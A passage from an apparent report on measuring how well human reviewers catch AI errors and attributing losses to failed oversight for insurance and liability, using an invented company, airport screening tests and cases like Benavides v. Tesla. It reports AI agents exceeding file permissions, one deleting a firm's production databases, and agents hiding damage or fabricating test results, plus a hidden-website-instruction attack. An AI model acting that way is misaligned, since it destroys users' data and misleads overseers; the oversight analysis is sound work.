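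It is better to compare the override rate with a separate measurement of the AI system's error rate, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override 1% of its outputs, they cannot be catching more than a fifth of its errors. But this comparison gives only the maximum share of errors that reviewers could be catching. The invented company's reviewers override 2.68% of decisions from a system that is wrong 1% of the time, so they could be catching all of the errors, some of them or none.

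A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. The risk-software vendor Kovrr argues in *Human in the Loop* that oversight adds value only where the reviewer is more accurate than the model. The invented company's reviewers would fail that test, since they make 2,280 mistakes a year (300 misses and 1,980 false alarms) and the AI system makes 1,000. But a miss and a false alarm may cost different amounts. By catching 700 of the system's mistakes, the reviewers save $280,000 in claims, so before counting their pay, review saves money if each false alarm costs less than about $141.

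Reviewers' rate of agreement with the AI system is one minus the override rate. Agreement between reviewers is a separate measure, but it will be perfect if they all approve everything.

Review time is better evidence of bad review than of good review. Nobody can read a patient's file in the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. But Recchia and colleagues' freelancers researched each answer for about 20 minutes and still became more confident in wrong ones. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* treats a near-zero override rate combined with a very short median review time as a sign that reviewers catch few errors. This is a sensible warning sign, but the combination could also mean that an accurate system is handling easy cases.

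Written reasons can add some evidence of how well reviewers work. Kovrr and Darapaneni et al. advise companies to require a reason for approving an output as well as for overriding it. If a reviewer enters the same phrase forty times, she probably did not think much about each case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rejection and correction rates.

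### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly. A company could run one as follows:

1. Collect errors that the AI system has really made, or alter correct outputs to resemble them. Have an expert confirm that each one is wrong and that a competent reviewer could tell from the file.
2. Mix these cases into the normal queue at random, under a normal workload.
3. Record whether the reviewer objects, and whether she identifies the actual error.
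4. Withdraw every planted case before it affects a customer.

The last step is easy when nothing takes effect without approval, but harder when the reviewer only monitors an agent and can interrupt it, because a planted deletion would go ahead unless she stopped it. Such a test needs a copy of the system with no access to real data.

Scoring also takes care, because people can disagree about whether a reviewer found an error. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that AI models inserted into scientific papers, annotators judged whether another model had identified the error, and they disagreed in 32 of 285 cases (11%). The benchmark's filters also changed the mix of errors, and one filtering step removed nearly all the implementation errors. A company that discards unsuitable test cases should check that it has not discarded a whole type of error.

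Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for checked baggage in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By 2000, American airports were preparing to store each screener's responses and download them for the FAA every three months, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*. In the UK, the method is part of the regulated aviation security programme, and the contractor QinetiQ reviews the images for the authorities.

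*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It analyses about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software inserted a fictional threat into the images of 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. A screener who pressed the alarm button learned at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she had to examine the bag again without the inserted threat, so that a real threat in the same bag would not get through because of the test.

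At the airport's rate, the invented company would plant about 2,900 errors a year alongside the 1,000 real ones. Reviewers would encounter errors almost four times as often, which could make them more alert. Airports use the method partly to counter the prevalence effect. If the company planted errors for only one month, the result would probably overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year. Planting them all year would make any extra alertness part of its normal review.

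### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted errors. If they missed 10% of errors on average, they would have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, reviewers would have to catch about 300 in a row.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and warns against treating a run without failures as proof of safety.

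At the upper limit of a 10% miss rate, the invented company would have $40,000 in expected claims a year, but this limit is not a best estimate, because flawless reviewers would also make 30 straight catches. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. They recommend combining the test results with prior knowledge. For example, an underwriter might expect a 30% miss rate and give that expectation the weight of ten earlier test cases, three of them missed. After 30 straight catches, her estimate would be 3 misses in 40, or 7.5%.

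Most teams will miss some of the planted errors. The table shows the 95% range for a team that catches 70% of them, and the resulting range of the invented company's expected claims if everything else in the loss equation is known.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Range for the catch rate | Range for expected annual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% | $68,000 to $192,000 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | $88,000 to $160,000 |
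| 300 | 210 | 65% to 75% | $100,000 to $140,000 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% | $108,000 to $132,000 |

Thirty errors are enough to identify a terrible team or support a claim that a team is excellent, but too few to distinguish a mediocre team from a fairly good one with much confidence. Three hundred seems a reasonable minimum for a company of this size.

These ranges assume that each planted error is a separate trial. If the 300 errors are 30 kinds with ten variants each, a reviewer who misses one variant will probably miss others of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same kind, the test gives only as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent errors. Correcting for this clustering can change a conclusion. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, reports in its full title that such a correction removed its planted-defect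 result.

Scoring individual reviewers takes far more planted errors than scoring a team. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. If the invented company had ten reviewers, it could learn a good deal about the team from 300 planted errors, but each reviewer would see only 30, too few to justify disciplining anyone.

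### Whether the test resembles the work

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. This problem arose in software engineering when Mills proposed planting defects in programs to estimate how many real ones remained. Musa objected that planted defects are much easier to find because it is hard to make them resemble natural ones (as reported in Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*).

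The invented company could easily underestimate its losses by planting too many obvious errors. Its real errors are half obvious and half near misses, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the near misses, or 70% overall. If 80% of the planted errors were obvious, reviewers would catch 85% of them, and the expected annual claims would appear to be $60,000 instead of $120,000. The company can avoid this by reporting a catch rate for each type of error and weighting the rates by the real mix. An automated checker's catch rate can also vary by type. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in scientific papers, and an AI checker found 67% of those in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references.

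Reviewers may also recognise a test, or try harder because they know that tests happen. Airport screeners know about the monitoring and can tell that some of the images are fake. Buser and colleagues cite work by Riz à Porta and colleagues in which screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. To check whether the scores still reflected how well screeners detect real items, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these, a lower share than of the projected images, but a score one standard deviation higher on the projected images was associated with almost 50% higher odds of detection in the covert tests.

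This is good evidence that a seeded test can rank reviewers or show a change over time, but weaker evidence that it can measure the absolute catch rate, which the loss equation needs. A company can check for the same bias by asking reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were planted, and by comparing the time they spent on planted and real cases. It could also reuse real errors that an earlier reviewer missed. These would be harder to catch than invented ones, but would include only errors that somebody eventually discovered.

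A company whose premium depends on the result also has a reason to choose errors that are easy to catch. Someone outside the company should therefore select or check the errors, as QinetiQ does for British airports.

### Independent second review

A company can avoid using artificial errors by having a second person check real decisions. The simplest way is to audit a random sample of approvals, which Darapaneni and colleagues recommend as a check for rubber-stamping. But when errors are rare, an audit has to cover many approvals to give a precise estimate. The invented company approves 97,320 decisions a year, 300 of them wrong, so an audit of 1,000 approvals would find about three errors. With that result, the 95% range for missed errors over the whole year would be roughly 60 to 850.

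The auditor will miss errors too. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Some of the difference may be false alarms by the automated reviewer, but a clinician's audit that found no errors would still be weak evidence that the notes had none.

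Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, allows for imperfect reviewers. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same decisions. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same errors. The second reviewer has found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests that she catches half of all errors. If her 30 are half of the total, there are 60:

Estimated total = errors found by first × errors found by second ÷ errors found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

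Suppose two reviewers independently check the same work. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60 errors. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 escaped both. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the second's is 50%. The company must record which errors each reviewer found, because totals alone do not show the overlap. Chapman's variant adds one to each count before the calculation and subtracts one at the end. It gives 59.5 here and still works when the reviewers have no errors in common. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found this variant the most suitable of six models for two inspectors.

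The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error the first missed than any other error. In practice, both tend to overlook the same near misses. They therefore find more of the same errors than they would by chance, so the formula overestimates their catch rates and underestimates the total number of errors. With the invented company's mix of 500 obvious errors and 500 near misses, each reviewer would find 700 errors, about 552 of which both would find. The formula gives a total of 887 instead of 1,000. It implies that both reviewers missed about 39 errors, when the true number is about 152.

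The underestimate can be worse. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated documents with 30 defects and two inspectors of clearly unequal skill. The median estimate was about 37% too low when a third of the defects were very hard to find, and 63% too low when two thirds were. Briand and colleagues tested the method on documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected, and concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

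False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost" animal that nobody ever captures again, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If 6 of the second reviewer's 30 "errors" were correct decisions, the estimated total should be 48, not 60. An expert therefore has to confirm every reported error before the company calculates the total.

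The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and ideally she should decide before seeing the AI system's answer, which can mislead both reviewers in the same way. Using an AI system as the second reviewer would be cheaper, but it may miss the same errors as the system under review. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports that a second model agreed with all 40 judgements it rechecked, but does not call this verification because the models could make the same errors. Even if they didn't, 40 agreements would only put the disagreement rate below about 7%.

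### Following decisions until the truth is known

Sometimes the best check on a reviewer is what happens later. A bank learns whether a borrower repays, and a hospital may learn from a biopsy whether a scan showed cancer. The company picks a random sample of approved decisions, fixes in advance what will count as an error and how long to wait, and then follows each case to its outcome. It should follow overridden decisions as well, because some of the overrides will have been wrong. The catch rate is then:

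Catch rate = correct overrides ÷ (correct overrides + approved errors)

If the invented company followed 10,000 approvals, it would expect to find about 31 errors. Scaled up to the full year, that gives a range of roughly 200 to 430 missed errors, much narrower than the range from the audit of 1,000. Waiting for claims would be a poor substitute because only 5% of missed errors lead to one.

The outcome of a decision does not always show whether the decision was sound. A borrower may fall ill and default on a sound loan, or repay a reckless one. Many errors also prevent the company from seeing the outcome that would reveal them. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant never sees her repay. To find such errors, an expert must re-examine a sample of refusals, or the lender must follow applicants who borrowed elsewhere. Results can also take years, and by then the company may have replaced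 both the AI system and the reviewers.

The invented company could use outcomes mainly to check its seeded tests. If reviewers caught 85% of the planted errors but only an estimated 70% of real ones, based on outcomes, the planted errors would probably be too easy to catch.

### What safety engineers assume about people

Engineers in chemical plants and nuclear power stations have long assigned failure probabilities to people. In layer of protection analysis, they list the barriers between a fault and an accident and give each one a probability of failing when needed. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without protection. If an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank should overflow about once in 1,000 years. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the barriers fail independently.

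The probability that a person fails to respond correctly to an alarm is usually taken to be 0.1. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept this figure on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, one person can carry out the response, and the operator can see whether it worked. If the operator has to diagnose a new kind of fault, they give the response no credit for reducing risk.

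When the conditions are not met, analysts can turn to human reliability analysis, which estimates how working conditions change the chance of error. Bridges and colleagues adapt a method called SPAR-H, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their version starts from an error probability of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for time, stress, training, fatigue and so on. One factor depends on n, the number of times a year the operator practises or performs the response:

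Practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1,000)²

An operator who practises once a year has a practice factor of about 27, which gives a failure probability of about 2%. If she barely has enough time, a further factor of 10 raises that probability to about 22%, and the response earns no credit because its failure probability exceeds 10%.

Bridges and colleagues prefer drills to calculations. At three companies, operators passed all 98 drills covering 12 alarm responses, which puts the pooled failure rate below about 3%. But each response had only 5 to 12 drills, and five straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The pooled figure is therefore convincing only if the responses are alike, as the authors believe. The drills also began with a supervisor handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so they did not test whether the operator would have noticed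 it.

Most of the job of reviewing an AI system's outputs is noticing errors. In a chemical plant, an alarm tells the operator that something is wrong, and the task is usually fairly simple, with one action per step, according to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011). An AI system's error usually looks like all its other outputs. Deciding whether a plausible rejection of a credit application is wrong is closer to diagnosing a new fault, which layer of protection analysis (LOPA) doesn't count as a safeguard. The reviewer also may not be an independent safeguard if she relies on evidence that the AI system selected for her.

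The figure of 0.1 therefore does not apply to general review of AI output. It would give the invented company a 90% catch rate and expected claims of $40,000, a third of the true figure. For a narrower task, such as stopping an agent after an alarm shows it has exceeded its refund limit, 0.1 could be a reasonable starting point. Even then, frequent needless alarms would make the reviewer less dependable, a problem *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* discusses for plant operators.

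The consultancy Risknowlogy argues in *Operators and Safety Instrumented Functions* that a failure probability for an operator is not very useful because people do not fail like hardware, and some companies give human responses no credit. An insurer cannot easily take that position, because it needs some estimate of the reviewers' reliability to set a price. It can still follow the rule in Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* that a protection layer, whether human or equipment, gets credit only if the plant has tested it and keeps testing it.

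### When the AI system changes

A catch rate describes how well a particular team checks a particular version of an AI system. An update can change the mix of errors, and the system's performance can drift without an update as the cases it receives change. Old results may not apply to a new version even if its accuracy is similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

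Test scores can also drift over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of projected threats over the four years. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

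Frequent small tests are slow to reveal a decline. Suppose the invented company plants 25 errors a month and investigates whenever reviewers catch 13 or fewer. If the true catch rate is 70%, the company would get a false alert about once every two years. Suppose the rate then fell to 53%, as in the earlier example of an update that removed mostly obvious errors. The company would have almost an even chance of missing the drop in the first month.

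A company could react sooner to an update that changes the mix of errors if it measured a separate catch rate for each type of error. Before release, it can estimate the new mix by having experts check a sample of the new version's outputs. If reviewers still catch each type as often as before, the company can then calculate the new overall catch rate from that mix. It would need to plant new errors mainly to check whether reviewers had become better or worse at catching each type, and whether the update had introduced a type they had never seen.

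## Deciding how much of a loss failed oversight caused

A catch rate describes how a team performs over many decisions, but a claim is about one decision. Suppose the invented company's AI system wrongly refuses a customer, a reviewer approves the refusal, and the customer claims $8,000. A competent reviewer might also have missed the error, in which case better oversight would not have prevented the loss.

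### The counterfactual question

To find out whether poor oversight caused a loss, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if a competent, properly equipped reviewer had checked the same output. Poor oversight caused the loss if that reviewer would have objected in time to prevent it. If the reviewer could have prevented only part of the harm, poor oversight caused only that part.

The loss attributed to failed oversight depends on what the company's reviewers are compared with. They cause no loss if the alternative is no review, but are responsible for every error they miss if the standard is perfect review. Competent review lies between the two and shows what the company could realistically have avoided.

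The imagined reviewer has enough time and information, even if the real one did not. A loss can therefore be due to poor oversight without being the real reviewer's fault, for example if she had only ten seconds per case.

One way to test whether competent review would have stopped an error is to put the case, unmarked, into the normal queues of several competent reviewers. This is fairer than asking an expert whether the error was obvious, because errors tend to look obvious once somebody has pointed them out. If eight out of ten reviewers catch the error, the best estimate is an 80% chance that competent review would have stopped it, though with so few reviewers the 95% range is 49% to 94%.

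### Dividing a loss between two necessary causes

Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a competent reviewer would have caught the AI error behind the $8,000 claim. The error and the missed check are then both but-for causes of the full $8,000, because preventing either one would have prevented the loss. Attributing $8,000 to each gives $16,000, twice the actual loss, so the but-for test can identify the causes but cannot divide the loss between them.

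The Shapley value does divide it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule in 1953 for sharing out what a group produces together. To apply it here, the investigator introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Added by the AI error | Added by the missed check |
|---|---|---|
| AI error first | $0 | $8,000 |
| Missed check first | $8,000 | $0 |
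| Average | $4,000 | $4,000 |

A loss occurs only when an AI error is combined with poor review, because a competent reviewer would stop the error and poor review does no harm when the AI system is right. Whichever cause comes second therefore brings about the loss.

This equal split is a convention rather than a finding about the case. The rule gives equal shares to any two causes that play interchangeable roles in the loss, so two necessary causes always get half each, however careless the reviewer was. The split also depends on how the investigator counts causes. Suppose she divides the missed check into a reviewer's failure to open the file and a manager's failure to audit approvals, and both were necessary for the loss, along with the AI error. Each of the three causes now gets a third, so the share for oversight rises from half to two thirds, although the event is the same.

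Over a whole year, the Shapley value also differs from what better review would save. The company's AI errors would cost $40,000 with competent review but cost $120,000 with its actual reviewers. Averaging over both orders in which the two causes can be added assigns $80,000 to the AI errors and $40,000 to poor review. But raising the reviewers to the competent standard would save $80,000, and an insurer needs this figure to set the discount for better review. The Shapley figure is useful only if two parties, such as a deployer and its provider, have agreed to share losses that way.

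### The probability for a single claim

Often nobody can repeat the review under fair conditions, and the investigator has only catch rates to work with. The company's reviewers miss 300 errors a year, while competent reviewers would miss 100. If all of those 100 are among the 300, competent reviewers would have caught the other 200. The chance that poor oversight caused any given claim is then two thirds:

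Probability of causation = (competent catch rate − actual catch rate) ÷ (1 − actual catch rate) = (90% − 70%) ÷ 30% = 67%

Civil courts commonly ask whether the alleged cause more likely than not produced the loss. All 15 of the company's claims would pass that test, so a court would attribute the full $120,000 to poor oversight, even though poor oversight caused only $80,000 of it.

If the reviewers caught 82% of errors, they would miss 180 a year, and the probability would be 80 ÷ 180, or 44%. Every claim would then fail the test, so none of the $72,000 loss would be attributed to poor oversight, even though poor oversight caused $32,000 of it.

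| Actual catch rate | Expected annual loss | Probability of causation | Loss due to poor oversight | Loss attributed by the more-likely-than-not test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $120,000 | 67% | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 79% | $84,000 | 52% | $44,000 | $84,000 |
| 81% | $76,000 | 47% | $36,000 | $0 |
| 82% | $72,000 | 44% | $32,000 | $0 |

The result switches at a catch rate of 80%, where the company's reviewers miss twice as many errors as competent ones would. Raising the catch rate from 79% to 81% reduces the expected loss by $8,000 but the attributed loss by $84,000. A seeded test could not reliably show whether a company is above or below 80%. If reviewers caught 82% of 300 planted errors, the 95% range for their true catch rate would be about 77% to 86%.

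Attributing 44% of each claim to poor oversight would avoid the sudden jump and give the right total of $32,000, but it would be wrong for every individual claim. Of the nine claims expected at a catch rate of 82%, poor oversight caused about four entirely and had no effect on the other five.

All these probabilities assume that a competent reviewer catches everything the staff catch, but real reviewers notice different things. If a competent reviewer's catches were instead independent of the staff's, she would catch 90% of the 180 errors they missed, or 162, and every claim would pass the test easily. The company's loss due to poor oversight would still be $32,000, because she would also miss 82 errors that the staff caught, and those would harm other customers.

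The 44% is therefore the lowest probability consistent with these two catch rates. The real figure is probably between 44% and 90%, since reviewers tend to overlook the same near misses, though not always. The company could narrow this range by giving competent reviewers planted errors that its own staff had missed. If they caught well over half, the result would support the claimants under the more-likely-than-not test.

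### Agents that damage files

Researchers have also tried to attribute failures by classifying incident reports. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems.

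The AI model was a contributing factor in 168 of the 290 reports, and the harness, the software that carries out the agent's commands and asks for approval, was a factor in 218. Adding user review brings the total to 491 contributions. Because some reports have more than one contributing factor, these counts cannot show how much of the harm each factor caused. User review played a part in 36% of the reports and accounts for 21% of the contributions, but neither figure is the share of losses it caused. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated impact.

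It is also uncertain how many of the 105 a competent reviewer would have prevented. Some users who turned on automatic approval might have approved the harmful command anyway, because the prompts show commands, not their effects. For example, Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it can authorise any code hidden in the script. A competent reviewer would probably approve the request if she saw nothing else, but might refuse if she could see which files the script would change. Many of the 31 reports with uninformative prompts may therefore be oversight failures in which the user did nothing careless.

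Better tools can change what a competent reviewer could have done. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the file system held the changes back, so the user could reject them. A reviewer with this tool can see the effects before they become permanent, but she still has to read the list of changes.

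The time available to intervene matters just as much. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to the Infosecurity Magazine opinion column *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token (a digital key to another service) with too many permissions.

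A person watching the agent would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and stop it, so even a competent reviewer might have saved little or nothing. If the agent had needed a reviewer's approval before deleting anything, the deletion would have waited for her answer. She could have refused, provided the prompt made clear that the databases were live. Long before the incident, somebody could have restricted the token or stored a backup where the agent could not reach it. Such a backup from the previous day would have reduced the lost data from three months to one day.

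An investigator would therefore need to know which checks PocketOS had in place. If somebody approved the deletion without reading a clear prompt, the loss was an oversight failure. If the agent could delete databases without asking anyone, no reviewer missed anything, and the cause was the decision to give it that permission.

The column reports that the agent "confessed", but an agent's own account is weak evidence. Zhong and colleagues looked at how agents reacted after causing damage. Where the reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account, such as made-up test results. A record of the commands and their effects would be much more reliable.

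### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver who was supposed to supervise its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

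The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that both sides agreed before the trial that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. McGee, the driver, acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. His inattention was therefore a but-for cause, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes.

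The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design was also to blame. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The brief responds that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that time could have prevented the consequences of such reckless driving.

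McGee's record with Autopilot helped the plaintiffs. According to the court order, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The judge wrote that McGee's careless driving did not by itself make him solely responsible, especially since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to prevent the crash (Stempel, 2025).

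It is harder to say what would have happened with a different design. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. He was also doing more than supervising the car, since he had pressed the accelerator and overridden the cruise control's 45 mph limit.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

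An equal split of the compensatory damages would have cost Tesla about $65 million. The jury's percentages reflect blame rather than how much of the crash each party caused. Even if both failures were necessary for the crash, jurors could reasonably see one as worse. More than four fifths of the $243 million award is punitive, so an insurer that estimated only Tesla's causal share would have badly underestimated the total.

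In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court based this limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total Tesla owes would fall to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

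### The evidence that attribution needs

To judge what a competent reviewer would have done, an investigator needs to know what information the real reviewer had, how long she had to respond and what she could do to intervene. The investigator must also establish which version of the AI system was running and with what settings.

The Benavides case shows how detailed this evidence can be. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had shown McGee a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. McGee could have braked at any time, and he said nothing had prevented him. Even with this evidence, the two sides disagreed about which Autopilot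 functions were still active after he pressed the accelerator.

Some of the evidence was hard to get. The plaintiffs' expert recovered data from the Autopilot computer and concluded that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" within minutes of the crash, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla had told the plaintiffs that this data did not exist, and the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened.

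For most AI systems, the equivalent is to preserve the logs before they are overwritten. Some evidence may be outside the company's control. Trout and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden on a website. The website may have changed or disappeared by the time an investigator looks.

A log that records only a reviewer's name and the time she clicked "approve" is of limited use because it doesn't show what was on her screen. Trout and colleagues suggest recording each action and approval for AI agents, which can show whether the system asked for human review when it should have. Zhong and colleagues' file system records every change to a file and whether the user allowed or refused access. Neither kind of record can show whether the reviewer understood what she was approving.

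Better records can change which claims succeed. Suppose the invented company's reviewers catch 82% of errors, and the log shows that they spent less than two seconds on 60 of the 180 they missed. If competent reviewers would have caught 50 of those 60 and 30 of the other 120, the probability of causation is 83% for the hurried approvals and 25% for the rest. About three of the nine expected claims would then pass the more-likely-than-not test. Without the log, the probability of causation would be 44% for every claim, so all nine would fail.

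### Excluding failures of an upstream model

Many deployers build their systems on another company's general-purpose AI model, known as a foundation model. Insurers may want to exclude losses caused by faults in that model, because one fault could affect many policyholders at once. To apply this exclusion, an insurer must distinguish the model's errors from those caused by the deployer's software, instructions or data. Trout and colleagues call the exclusion "effectively unenforceable" unless the insurer has required the necessary logs in advance.

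They suggest that an investigator could run the original request on the foundation model alone, without the deployer's software. She may also need to check the data used to adapt the model, the documents the system retrieved and the instructions the deployer gave it. AI outputs can vary, so a single run is not enough. Suppose the invented company's full system repeats an error in 18 of 20 runs, while the foundation model alone makes it in 6 of 20. If the company's additions never correct an error the model would have made alone, they caused about two thirds of the errors in these runs, and the exclusion probably should not apply.

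This test is only informative if the investigator can recreate the original conditions. If the company did not record the model version, she may be testing a newer model that no longer makes the error, or makes it more often. If the company did not save the instructions and retrieved documents, she cannot tell whether they caused the error.

Every oversight failure begins with an AI error. Suppose the foundation model produced that error. A but-for reading of the exclusion would remove cover whenever the loss would not have happened without the model's error, even if a competent reviewer would easily have caught it. If the exclusion applied only when the model was the sole cause, it would never apply to an oversight failure, because the failed review is also a cause. The policy has to state which reading applies, even when logs show what happened.

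The cause assigned to a loss can also determine which insurance policy is relevant. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the same loss can look like a bad model output, a person's decision to rely on it or a supplier's failure, and that each description points to a different kind of insurance. The insurer Chubb warns in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* that legal costs can rise when nobody can show why a system reached a decision or whether slightly different conditions would have changed it.

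A full investigation would rarely be worthwhile for small claims. If rerunning the model and consulting expert reviewers cost $10,000, investigating one of the invented company's $8,000 claims would cost more than paying it. The company and its insurer could instead agree in advance to attribute a fixed share of each small loss to poor oversight, based on seeded tests, and fully investigate only large claims. They would still need to log every decision, because nobody can tell at the time which one will lead to a large claim.

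## Who is liable when a person approved an AI decision

Having a person approve AI decisions affects who pays for a mistake as well as how often mistakes get through. The customer whom the invented company wrongly refused might blame the reviewer who approved the refusal, the company that employs the reviewer, or the provider that built the AI system. To win damages, she normally has to prove that the defendant caused her loss, which is hard when a competent reviewer might have missed the error too. She also needs a legal rule that makes that defendant responsible. Careful review is a good defence under some of these rules but makes little difference under others.

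### The reviewer

In negligence law, a person is liable if she owed somebody a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in her position would have been, and caused harm as a result. An employee who approves the denial of an insurance claim without reading it might fit that description, but she seldom pays. Most legal systems make employers liable for what their employees do carelessly at work, and an employer has more money and usually insurance. The patients suing over Cigna's PxDx program, for example, named two Cigna companies as defendants but none of the doctors who signed the denials.

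Some laws exclude personal liability. In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, or under the federal law against age discrimination. The appeals court reasoned that an employer who has to pay damages will quickly correct the employee responsible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

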